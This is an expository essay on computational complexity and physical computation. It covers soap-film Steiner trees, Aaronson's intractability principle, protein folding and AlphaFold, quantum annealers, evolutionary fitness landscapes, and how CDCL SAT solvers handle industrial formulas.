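A Steiner tree is the shortest network of straight segments that connects a set of points, where segments may also meet at extra points. Finding one is NP-hard. According to computer science folklore, if one joins two glass plates with pegs and dips them in soapy water, surface tension shortens the film until it forms a Steiner tree connecting the pegs. In 2004 Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor used this to argue that P = NP, since a computer can efficiently simulate a soap film.

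A film can get stuck in a tree that isn't the shortest, as with four pegs at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1 by 1.2. The shortest tree has a central segment parallel to the long sides and two arms at each end, with a total length of about 2.93. If the central segment is parallel to the short sides instead, the length is about 3.08. In both trees the films meet at 120° and their pulls balance. To get from the longer tree to the shorter one, the film would first have to lengthen to about 3.12 as the central segment shrank to a point, leaving an X.

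In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson describes testing soap films with glass plates, copper rods and standard test problems of three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest tree, but not always, and it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce different trees. Some films failed to connect all the pegs, and others contained triangular bubbles, which no Steiner tree can have. Even with four or five pegs, a film sometimes took about ten seconds to settle. The experiment was small and informal, but it was enough to refute the claim that soap films always form the shortest tree.

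### Exotic computers

Aaronson also surveyed more ambitious proposals. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine that could do exact arithmetic on real numbers, including rounding down, could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time by packing exponentially many digits into one number. But physics appears to limit the information in any region to about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface, so no physical quantity can store unlimited digits.

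Relativity could let a computer run for exponentially longer than its user has to wait, but the user would need an exponential amount of fuel. The user could leave the computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light, and return after it has finished. At a fraction v of the speed of light, the computer runs for 1/√(1 − v²) times as long as the trip lasts for the traveler. The energy of the spaceship grows by the same factor.

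A quantum computer can hold all 2ⁿ assignments to a formula in superposition, but a measurement reveals only one of them. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1994 that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidate solutions needs about 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ steps for 200 variables.

DNA computing avoids exponential running time by using an exponential amount of DNA. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) describes how Leonard Adleman used DNA strands in 1994 to find a path visiting each of seven points exactly once. The strands joined in parallel to form possible paths, and chemical steps then picked out a solution. For 200 points, the method would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

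Aaronson points out that most of these proposals don't use the structure of the problem. They would work equally well if the formula were a black box that could only be used to check whether a candidate was correct. Their failure is therefore evidence against physical shortcuts for brute-force search, but it leaves open whether a physical system can exploit structure.

### Intractability as a physical principle

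The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that an ordinary computer can efficiently compute anything that any physical device can compute efficiently. In 1986, Anastasios Vergis, Kenneth Steiglitz and Bradley Dickinson gave a version for analogue machines, which holds that a digital computer can simulate any finite analogue computer in time polynomial in the resources the analogue computer uses. Those resources include energy, material and precision as well as time.

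Quantum computers probably violate the original thesis, because they can factor large numbers in polynomial time and no known classical algorithm can. Broersma and colleagues therefore suggest a version that uses a quantum computer as the standard. Nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems either, though.

Aaronson proposed treating the intractability of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists could then use it to judge new theories. It would count against time travel into the past and nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics, because both seem to make NP-complete problems easy, at least in the absence of errors.

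Aaronson gives a version for a fixed size to answer the objection that a statement about asymptotic running times has no physical content. In his version, no physical procedure can take any graph with 10⁸ points and decide correctly, with a probability of at least 2/3 and within 10⁸⁰ seconds, whether it contains 10⁷ points that are all connected to each other.

Another objection is that physical principles forbid things outright, whereas Aaronson's principle only implies that something takes very long. But the second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid things outright either, since the gas in a box will eventually gather on one side by chance, after a time exponential in the number of particles. Unlike the second law, though, Aaronson's principle could be refuted without any experiment, by a mathematical discovery such as a proof that P = NP.

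A principle about factoring would rule out even quantum computers, but Aaronson argues that the principle should concern NP-complete problems because a fast method for solving them would have far greater consequences than fast factoring. It could find the shortest efficient description of any data, such as stock prices or the human genome, and so reveal much of what there is to understand about them.

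Aaronson's principle is that no device can efficiently solve NP-hard problems in general, meaning on every instance. This would still be true if every instance that nature produced were easy, so the principle is compatible with the structure argument.

### Protein folding

Proteins do seem to find good configurations quickly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function usually depends on that shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain couldn't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ per second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second, a discrepancy known as Levinthal's paradox.

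As 2-SAT shows, a large number of possibilities doesn't make a problem hard. The evidence that protein folding is hard comes from simplified models, especially the HP model, which has two kinds of amino acid: H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. Consecutive amino acids occupy neighbouring points of a lattice, and the chain can't cross itself. Its energy falls by one unit for each pair of H's that are neighbours on the lattice but not along the chain.

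In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a chain in this model can reach a given energy is NP-complete on a cubic lattice, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a square lattice. Berger and Leighton designed chains that encode a version of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into a fixed number of boxes. The H's in these chains can form a perfect cube only if the items fit. The proofs concern specially designed sequences in a simplified model. William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast algorithm that guarantees about three-eighths of the maximum number of contacts on the cubic lattice.

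Joseph Bryngelson, José Onuchic, Peter Wolynes and others explained fast folding by the shape of the energy landscape. In a natural protein, energy tends to fall as more of the chain approaches its final arrangement, so the landscape resembles a rough funnel. Partly correct shapes are already favoured, so the chain can find its final shape in stages. In the extreme case where each amino acid could find its position independently, 100 of them would need at most 300 trials. Real amino acids affect each other, but in a funnel their interactions mostly favour the same final shape.

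In a random sequence these preferences often conflict, as in a frustrated spin glass, and many very different shapes have nearly the same low energy. In 1994, Andrej Šali, Eugene Shakhnovich and Martin Karplus simulated lattice chains of 27 units with random interactions. The chains that folded quickly were those whose lowest-energy shape had a much lower energy than the other shapes.

Evolution favours amino acid sequences that fold reliably, because an organism can rarely use a protein that folds unpredictably. Broersma and colleagues therefore describe natural proteins as a tractable subset of all amino acid sequences. Aaronson writes that if someone built an artificial protein to encode a hard 3-SAT formula, there would be no particular reason for it to fold as quickly or reliably as natural proteins do.

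Even natural proteins can fail to reach their lowest-energy shape. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other copies of the same protein misfold, and they cause Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. Many other proteins can clump into fibres that are more stable than their working shape, and cells use helper molecules called chaperones to prevent this. The bacterial enzyme α-lytic protease is an extreme case, because its working shape is less stable than the unfolded chain. Researchers estimated in 1998 that it would take about 1,800 years for half of the chains to fold unaided. The bacterium makes the enzyme with an extra segment that speeds up folding and is later destroyed, which leaves the enzyme trapped in its working shape.

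### What AlphaFold's success shows

In a 2020 competition, Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median error of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres along the protein backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. It was trained on roughly 170,000 known structures and doesn't simulate the motion of a protein as it folds.

AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so correlated changes indicate which parts are close together. AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available.

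This is some of the best evidence for premise 3 outside engineering. Evolution left regularities in proteins, and people found a learning algorithm that can exploit them. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show that it could find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary sequence. A sequence built to encode a bin-packing problem has no evolutionary relatives and may have no single stable shape. Networks like AlphaFold can also predict the shapes of many artificial proteins without natural relatives, but designers choose those sequences to fold reliably. This limitation hardly matters for most of biology and medicine, which supports premise 4 in this field.

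### Quantum annealers

Some companies build machines that search for low-energy states of a chosen problem. D-Wave's quantum annealers use superconducting circuits as spins. A strong field first puts every spin into a superposition of +1 and −1, and the machine then gradually replaces the field with the couplings of the problem. If the change is slow enough, the spins end in the ground state.

How slowly an annealer must run to be guaranteed to reach the minimum depends on the smallest spectral gap during the process. Xie, Ievlev and Kamenev (2026) explain in *When Do Quantum Correlations Matter for Quantum Annealing?* that this gap shrinks exponentially with problem size for difficult problems. Large annealers therefore run too fast for the guarantee to apply and usually stop above the minimum. The practical question is whether they get close to it faster than ordinary computers do.

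In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, Munoz-Bauza and Lidar (2024) used a D-Wave annealer with error correction to find spin-glass configurations within about 1% of the lowest energy. They reported that its running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of the best classical method they tested.

Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, reran the same problems, with 142 to 1,322 variables, using simulated bifurcation, a classical algorithm that simulates oscillators, each of which gradually settles into one of two states. On a single graphics processor, its running time grew about as fast as the annealer's or more slowly for targets within about 1% of the minimum. It also handled problems with 38,320 variables, for which an annealer would need at least 150,000 physical qubits.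 Neither method overcomes NP-hardness, because the running time stops growing polynomially as the target approaches the exact minimum.

Pawłowski and colleagues found a possible advantage on three-dimensional spin glasses, where the annealer's time grew more slowly if they counted only annealing. The advantage disappeared once they included the time to program the machine and read out the answer, though a faster interface might restore it. *Quantum-Classical Hybrid Methods for Optimization* (2026), a review, adds that the problems tested so far are too small for firm conclusions about scaling.

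Xie and colleagues tested whether quantum effects help by comparing D-Wave machines with a classical simulation that used the same couplings and schedule but left out entanglement. On a uniform chain of 1,000 spins, the excess energy fell with annealing time t as t^(−0.48) on the D-Wave machine and as t^(−0.37) in the simulation, a clear quantum advantage. On spin glasses, the machine and the simulation scaled alike, at about t^(−0.82) in two dimensions and about t^(−0.9) in three. So the advantage disappeared on the frustrated problems, where it would be most useful, though these results come from one representative instance of each type of spin glass.

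Whether a quantum annealer beats classical methods can depend on which classical solvers it is compared with. *When Does Quantum Annealing Outperform Classical Methods?* (2026) reports advantages for a D-Wave machine over solvers including simulated annealing and commercial software, on artificial problems with very rugged energy landscapes. Simulated annealing, which imitates slow cooling, can be a weak baseline.

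*The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization* (Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues, 2026) compares a solver that combines an IBM quantum processor and classical steps with purely classical methods, using 20 problems with 156 variables each. On the sparser half of the problems, the solver typically needed 13.7 seconds to reach the target energy with 99% probability, while simulated annealing needed 45.7 seconds. But an improved version of parallel tempering, which runs copies of the system at different temperatures and swaps them, needed only 1.9 seconds. The researchers, several of whom work for IBM or the quantum software company Kipu Quantum, say that their results don't establish a quantum advantage.

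A problem from manufacturing gave similar results. In the binary paint shop problem, each car model appears twice in a fixed queue and must get a different colour each time, with as few colour changes as possible. *Beyond Quantum Advantage* (2026) found that D-Wave's Advantage2 was competitive on small instances, but its solutions got worse beyond 40 cars, probably because of hardware limits.

Even if D-Wave's best-known claim partly holds up, it shows an advantage in predicting how a quantum system evolves, which is a different task from finding its ground state. In 2025 its researchers reported that an annealer had simulated the quantum dynamics of spin glasses beyond the reach of classical computers. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025) then reproduced part of the experiment classically. D-Wave's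 researchers replied in a *Comment on* that paper (2025) that this narrowed the range of their claim but didn't eliminate it. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) has since roughly matched the machine's accuracy on all four lattice types in the experiment, though larger cases of one three-dimensional type remained difficult.

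### Ising machines and memcomputing

Ising machines are devices that seek low-energy states of coupled spins, and many use ordinary electronics. To solve a SAT formula on one, a user converts each clause into an energy penalty. Efe, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Limits of Ising Machines for Circuit-Derived SAT* that this conversion can make structure harmful. If a circuit fixes one variable, a SAT solver follows the consequences and removes many other variables from the search. An Ising machine encodes the fixed value as just another penalty, so it may violate that value.

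Efe and colleagues tested this on formulas for splitting a number into two prime factors. Simplifying the formulas beforehand changed a classical solver's performance by less than a factor of 3 and the Ising approach's by more than a factor of 150. The simplification, along with a better way of dividing the problem into parts, let a 45-spin chip factor 11-bit numbers, which are all below 2,048, up from 8-bit numbers. The formulas therefore contain structure that a SAT solver can exploit but an Ising machine can't unless someone extracts it first.

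Memcomputing machines process information in interacting memory cells. Their inventors, Fabio Traversa and Massimiliano Di Ventra, claimed that such machines could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and demonstrated an early version with six cells. Broersma and colleagues object that this version needs exponentially increasing precision as problems grow, and that a few small instances don't show how it scales.

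A later digital version exists mainly as equations that ordinary computers solve, so if it took polynomial time on every instance, P would equal NP. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) used this version as the starting point for an automated search for better 3-SAT solvers and evaluated 414 designs. It warns that a solver that looks fast at 100 variables may scale poorly beyond 1,000.

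### Inferring easiness from nature's successes

Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, if a natural process reliably finds the lowest-energy state with modest time and resources, then a computer, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate the process and find the same state. The instances that the process solves must therefore form a computationally easy family. An efficient simulation may still require a great deal of computation. In 2010, simulating one millisecond of a small protein's motion took a purpose-built supercomputer.

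The failure of physical systems to solve NP-hard problems quickly supports complexity theory, because a device that quickly solved hard instances of every size would have been strong evidence against it. But failure is a less reliable sign that a problem is hard than success is that it is easy. When Xie and colleagues ran a two-dimensional spin glass on a D-Wave annealer, it stopped at a state with more energy than the ground state. Yet the spin glass had no magnetic field, so a matching algorithm could find its exact ground state in polynomial time.

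## Evolution as a solver and as a source of easy problems

Evolution is a physical process too, so anything it has found must be easy in the weak sense that it could be found with the time and organisms available on Earth. Bacteria have existed for at least 3.5 billion years. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) estimates that this allows at most about 10¹⁴ generations. With roughly 10³⁰ bacteria alive at a time, there may have been about 10⁴⁴ cell divisions. A computer that simulated 10¹⁸ divisions per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years to repeat them.

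Evolution's successes also don't show that biological problems in general are easy. An organism only has to reproduce well enough to leave descendants, and very many genotypes may do that. Finding the fittest genotype, or a gene for one particular function, can be much harder. Most lineages that failed to solve their problems died out, so the surviving ones are a biased sample.

### Epistasis and adaptive walks

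Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. Each genotype has a fitness, or rate of reproduction, and two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. With n genes that each come in two versions, there are 2ⁿ genotypes, and each has n neighbours.

Epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on the other genes. Suppose one gene can be a or A and another can be b or B:

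| Genotype | Fitness with sign epistasis | Fitness with reciprocal sign epistasis |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ab | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| aB | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the middle column, changing a to A is harmful next to b and helpful next to B, which is called sign epistasis. An adaptive walk is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness, and the only such walk from ab to AB goes through aB. In the right-hand column, each mutation is harmful alone but the two together are helpful, which is called reciprocal sign epistasis. This makes ab a local peak, so no adaptive walk leads from it to AB.

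Adaptive walks are a reasonable model when beneficial mutations are so rare that each spreads through the population before the next one appears. Without sign epistasis, every adaptive walk reaches the single peak in at most n steps. Wright worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks, but he assumed that selection would easily carry them to the nearest peak.

### Peaks that are hard to reach

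Kaznatcheev (2013) challenged that assumption in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, using the NK model, a standard model of landscapes with many peaks. How much each of the n genes contributes to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of K other genes. An algorithm can find the highest peak in polynomial time if K is 0 or 1, but finding even a local peak is PLS-complete if K is 2 or more.

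A problem is in the class PLS (polynomial local search) if fast algorithms can produce a first candidate, score it, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there isn't one. A local peak always exists, because the score can't rise forever, but the climb may be extremely long. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Theorists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

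The proof uses weighted 2-SAT, in which every two-literal clause has a weight. The task is to find an assignment where flipping any one variable doesn't increase the total weight of the satisfied clauses. Ordinary 2-SAT is easy, but this problem is PLS-complete. Kaznatcheev's landscape has one gene for each variable and one for each clause. Each clause gene interacts only with the genes of its two variables, so K = 2 is enough. It adds the clause's weight to the fitness if the clause is satisfied, and 1 more if the clause gene itself is on. At any local peak, all the clause genes are therefore on, and the variable genes form a local optimum of the weighted 2-SAT problem.

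For some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n, there are landscapes with K = 2 and starting genotypes from which every adaptive walk takes at least 2^(cn) steps. This follows without any conjecture. If, as conjectured, PLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no evolutionary process that a computer can simulate efficiently will quickly reach a local peak on every such landscape, even with sexual reproduction, random drift or large mutations.

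A landscape can be slow to climb even if it has only one peak. A semismooth landscape may have sign epistasis but has no reciprocal sign epistasis. It always has a single peak, and from every genotype some adaptive walk reaches it in at most n steps, where n is the number of genes. Yet in 2006 Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó constructed semismooth landscapes where a walk that picks randomly among the beneficial mutations almost always needs at least e^(c·n^(1/3)) steps. In 2019 Kaznatcheev constructed semismooth landscapes that are slow for greedy walks, which always move to the fittest neighbour. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Kaznatcheev's paper with 120 genes, where a population taking one step per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. These results also don't depend on unproven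 conjectures.

Greedy walks can take exponential time on landscapes that random walks climb quickly. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, showed this for landscapes in which the best version of each gene is settled once certain other genes have reached their final versions.

A real population couldn't complete an exponentially long climb. For selection to outweigh chance in a population of 10⁸, a mutation has to raise fitness by at least about one part in 10⁸. A tenfold rise in fitness can include at most about 230 million such steps, however many genes are involved. On a longer climb, many steps would be too small for selection to favour reliably, and the population would drift before it reached the peak.

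### Which gene networks make the climb short

A gene-interaction network connects genes that affect each other's contribution to fitness. Kaznatcheev, David Cohen and Peter Jeavons used such networks in *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) to ask which landscapes are easy to climb. Several papers from 2026 show that adaptive walks can be long even when most genes interact with only a few others.

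The table gives the worst case for several kinds of network with n genes. It combines a summary from *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) with a newer result from *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (Kaznatcheev, 2026).

| Network | Longest adaptive walk | Greedy walk | Shortest adaptive walk |
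|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | n | n | n |
| Tree (no loops) | n(n + 1)/2 | About n² | n |
| Treedepth 3 | Exponential | At least about n² | At most 3n − 1 |
| Pathwidth 2 | Exponential | Exponential | Unknown |
| Pathwidth 3 | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| k hub genes | Unknown | At most 2²ᵏ(n − k + 1) | At most 2ᵏ(n − k) |

A network has treedepth 3 if removing one gene from every connected piece, three times in a row, leaves nothing. Cohen and colleagues' example is a "windmill" of triangles that all share one gene. With 81 genes, its longest adaptive walk has more than 10 million steps, although from any genotype at least one walk finishes within 242 steps. How long evolution takes on such a landscape depends on which beneficial mutations happen to occur.

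Pathwidth measures how closely a network resembles a line. If it is 3, one can scan the network from end to end while looking at no more than four genes at a time. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) builds a network of pathwidth 3 from a chain of eight-gene modules. Every adaptive walk from a particular starting genotype in this network is exponentially long.

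An ordinary algorithm can still find the highest peak of this landscape quickly by working along the chain, as with classical particles on a line. So evolution can fail on a problem that is easy for a computer, because adaptive walks can't use the structure that the algorithm does. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that landscapes of pathwidth 2 always have at least one short adaptive walk.

Adaptive walks are provably short if a few hub genes take part in every interaction. Once the versions of the hub genes are fixed, each remaining gene has a best version that doesn't depend on the others. Kaznatcheev proved that with 1,000 genes and five hubs, a greedy walk takes at most about a million steps and a random one at most about 32 million on average. Some networks of n genes with k hubs have a genotype from which every walk takes at least (9/128) · 2ᵏ(n − k) steps, so any general bound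 on the length of walks must grow exponentially with the number of hubs.  Having only a few hubs is a demanding condition, because a single interaction between two other genes breaks it.

### Finding a new function

Adaptive walks start from a genotype that selection can improve. When a function doesn't exist yet, selection may have nothing to act on. Chatterjee and colleagues modelled this as a flat landscape with a target region, where a population changes only by chance until it reaches the target.

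DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from any given sequence in about three-quarters of its positions. Chance mutations push a population towards that distance. If a gene must be closer than this to an ideal sequence by a fixed fraction of its length, the expected time to find a sequence that qualifies grows exponentially with length. For example, if the gene has 1,000 letters and must match the ideal sequence in at least half its positions, only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴ qualifies, so even 10⁴⁴ random trials would almost certainly fail.

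If many searches run at once but all start far from the target, the chance of success stays tiny unless the number of searches is exponential. Recombination, which mixes genes from different individuals, shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution escapes this barrier by repeatedly starting from something close to the target. Gene duplication, for example, can keep producing spare copies of a gene that already does a similar job. Suppose a copy needs two particular mutations out of the 3,000 single-letter changes possible in a gene of 1,000 letters. The chance that its first two mutations are the right ones is about one in 4.5 million. Most copies drift away from the target, but with tens of millions of copies, some will probably get both mutations. For any fixed number of missing mutations, the number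 of copies needed grows only polynomially with the length of the gene.

This mechanism supports a limited version of the structure argument, in which a new problem is easy because it resembles one that evolution has already solved. It doesn't explain how the first solution arose. Some functions may be common among random sequences. For instance, David Bartel and Jack Szostak found a new catalytic RNA molecule in a large pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues don't think this explanation can work in general for long sequences.

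Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, published in 2009, treats evolution as a form of learning. An organism responds to its surroundings, for example by making an enzyme when certain chemicals are present, and its fitness measures how often it makes the ideal response. Selection acts only on this overall score, so evolution can't learn from individual cases as other learning methods can.

In Valiant's model, evolution can learn a simple rule such as "respond when these chemicals are all present" if each chemical is present or absent at random. It can't learn a parity rule, where the right response depends on whether an odd number of certain chemicals are present. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of the possible combinations of chemicals, so every wrong parity rule gets the same score and selection can't favour one that is closer to the right answer. This result doesn't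 depend on an unproven conjecture. It holds even without noise, although Gaussian elimination could then learn the rule quickly from individual cases. According to Kaznatcheev, biologists had not taken up Valiant's model by 2013, partly because it isn't expressed in terms they use.

### Measured landscapes

In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Most of the other orders failed because of sign epistasis, in which a mutation can be helpful or harmful depending on which other mutations are already present.

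In a much larger experiment, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) found a fitness landscape with many peaks that was still easy to climb. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* describes their study of an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They varied nine DNA letters in the enzyme's gene, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 genotypes, and grew a mixture of the edited bacteria with trimethoprim in six parallel cultures. They sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common, and used this to estimate the fitness of 261,382 of them.

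The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a random landscape would have, and only 74 of them had high fitness. The researchers simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points, using the measured fitness values, and 76.5% of the walks reached a high peak, in 5.6 steps on average. Adaptive walks could reach a typical high peak from 69% of the genotypes in the connected part of the landscape, but a typical low peak from only 28 genotypes. James O'Dwyer, a theoretical ecologist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023), noted that this outcome had not been guaranteed.

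All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme, and 78% of the walks to them began with a mutation that produced one of the two. Similar stretches of DNA encode these amino acids, so the same genotypes can reach many of the peaks. Papkou and colleagues point out that the genetic code evolved to limit the chemical effects of mutations. This may make the pattern common, in which case the evolution of the code made later evolution easier.

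Nine letters in one gene are too few to show how the length of a walk grows with the number of interacting positions. The experiment also covered only one drug at one dose, and it had little power to detect fitness differences below 5%. When the researchers treated these differences as zero, high peaks remained accessible, although the walks became longer.

Fitness peaks can be accessible even without special structure. Srivastava and colleagues report that even if every genotype's fitness is random, adaptive walks can reach an average peak from about 53% of all genotypes when sequences are long and each position has four possible letters. But populations may seldom take these paths.

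Sparse interactions can even make distant peaks less accessible. In an NK landscape with small K, a few interacting genes can form a barrier that persists whatever variants the other genes have. With enough such groups, almost every long path meets a barrier. Random landscapes have more peaks but lack these persistent barriers.

### Genotypes and phenotypes

Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, meaning the same physical form or function. For example, many RNA sequences fold into the same shape. Mutations that don't change the phenotype can bring a population to a genotype with new neighbours, opening routes that were closed before.

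In 2022, Sam Greenbury and colleagues studied three biologically realistic maps from genotypes to phenotypes. They gave the phenotypes random fitness values, except for a target that had the highest. Redundancy and other common features of the maps made the target easier to reach, even though the fitness values had no pattern.

In these maps, phenotypes that take less information to describe also tend to arise from many more genotypes, so evolution can produce simple, symmetrical forms even without selection for simplicity. This is good evidence for premise 2 of the structure argument. A 2015 study found that random RNA sequences predicted the range of shapes among natural RNAs that don't encode proteins, so the shapes found in nature may be mostly those that arise often by chance.

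The same bias can keep evolution from finding the best solution. In simulations, common phenotypes sometimes took over a population even when fitter but rarer ones were within reach. In Biomorphs, a computer model of branching body shapes, 68% of adaptive walks had stopped at a local peak after a million steps, and the other 32% were still moving among genotypes.

### What long experiments can show

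In 1988 Richard Lenski started an experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli* in a constant laboratory environment. After more than 50,000 generations they were still acquiring beneficial mutations, which Kaznatcheev takes as a sign that populations don't quickly reach a local peak.

But improvement can continue long after it begins even on a smooth landscape, because mutations with small benefits spread slowly. In a population of N bacteria, a mutation with advantage s takes roughly (2/s) · ln N generations to take over. For ten million bacteria, that is about 320 generations if the advantage is 10%, and about 32,000 if it is 0.1%. Once the most useful mutations have spread, progress slows whether or not many steps remain.

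Kaznatcheev also acknowledges that the bacteria might be crossing small valleys between peaks that are each easy to find. Lenski estimated that as few as 100 beneficial mutations had spread in the first 20,000 generations. An experiment like this can show that a population is still improving, but researchers would have to compare landscapes with different numbers of interacting genes to show that the time to reach a peak grows exponentially.

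Srivastava and colleagues say nobody knows whether the landscapes that produce very long adaptive walks are common, or even exist, outside mathematics, so it remains open whether such walks matter in nature. The models also leave out much of biology. In a large population, a few carriers of a harmful mutation may survive long enough for one to acquire a second mutation that makes the combination beneficial. The population can then cross a valley without becoming less fit as a whole. Environments also change, sometimes because of the organisms themselves, and this can move the peaks before a population reaches them.

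In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) claim that the history of life shows a limit on evolutionary search. They compared 6,519 species and found that average protein length increases with average gene length until genes reach about 1,500 DNA letters. Beyond that, genes keep getting longer, but the additional DNA mostly doesn't encode protein. They argue that finding longer proteins had become computationally infeasible, and that cells with a nucleus emerged when evolution shifted to other ways of regulating genes.

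Their evidence for a computational limit is weak. They measure difficulty by dividing the time evolution took to reach a given average gene length by that length, and this ratio peaks at a length near 1,500 letters. But they find that gene length grew exponentially, and for any exponentially growing length the ratio peaks when the length is e (about 2.72) times its starting value. Their estimated starting value of 554 letters puts the peak at about 1,506. The agreement with the observed threshold is interesting, but a peak would appear even if longer proteins were no harder to find. The resources needed to make long proteins and the time they take to fold could also explain the limit.

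### Problems shaped by evolution

Evolution can also make the problems that organisms face easier. When the immune system improves an antibody, it usually stops after six to eight DNA changes and takes only days. An enzyme raises the mutation rate in the antibody genes about a millionfold. Kaznatcheev suggests that evolution has shaped the antibody fitness landscape so that good antibodies are quick to find, much as it favours proteins that fold reliably. This supports the argument that improving antibodies is a structured, easy problem, but it makes antibodies a poor guide to how fast evolution usually works.

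Similarly, evolution might have given animals simple methods suited to the decisions they need to make. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines several theories of this kind, including the idea that the mind is a toolbox of simple rules. It concludes that they make thinking tractable only by leaving evolution to find suitable methods, which no algorithm can do in polynomial time for every possible environment. A general-purpose problem solver would be tractable to evolve but would face the hard problems itself. However, evolution only had to fit minds to the environments that actually occurred.

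## Industrial instances and the speed of SAT solvers

Human design, the third source named in premise 1, provides the best evidence for the structure argument. SAT solvers often quickly solve industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses, but the same solvers can fail on random formulas near the threshold ratio with several hundred variables. Researchers can also investigate the cause of this difference by measuring industrial formulas, generating artificial ones with the same features, and timing solvers on both.

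### How clause learning works

Most solvers used in industry rely on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s. Four clauses are enough to show the main steps:

(¬b ∨ f) ∧ (¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e)

The solver starts by deciding on a value for some variable, say a = true. No clause is down to its last literal yet, so this forces no other values. It then decides that b is true, and the first clause forces f to be true. Working out forced values is called propagation, and the 2-SAT algorithm does it too. Next the solver decides that c is true. The second clause now forces d to be true, and the third forces e to be true. Every literal in the fourth clause is now false, which is called a conflict.

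A plain backtracking search would change c to false, and it might later run into the same conflict by setting d to true. A CDCL solver first works out the cause of the conflict. Since e is either true or false, the third and fourth clauses together imply (¬a ∨ ¬d). Combining two clauses this way, by eliminating a variable that has a "not" in only one of them, is called resolution. The solver adds the new clause to the formula. Because b had nothing to do with the conflict, the solver jumps back past b to the point where it had set only a. There the learned clause forces d to be false, and the second clause forces c to be false. The solver sets b to true again, f follows, and every clause is true.

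On a large formula this cycle may repeat millions of times. Solvers usually pick variables that took part in recent conflicts. Every so often they restart, dropping all decisions but keeping the learned clauses, so that a bad early decision does less damage. On some formulas, clause learning makes a solver exponentially faster than plain backtracking (*An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, 2026).

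If a formula has no solution, the learned clauses eventually lead to a contradiction, and together they form a proof by resolution. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that a CDCL solver's running time therefore can't be much less than the length of the shortest such proof, whatever rules it uses to pick variables or restart. But a short proof doesn't guarantee a short running time, because finding one is NP-hard even when one exists, as Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. A full explanation of the solvers' speed has to show both that industrial formulas have short proofs and that solvers can find them.

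### Where industrial formulas come from

In hardware verification, an engineer may want to know whether an optimised circuit still computes the same function as the original. A SAT formula can describe both circuits with shared inputs and require some output to differ. If the formula has no solution, the circuits are equivalent.

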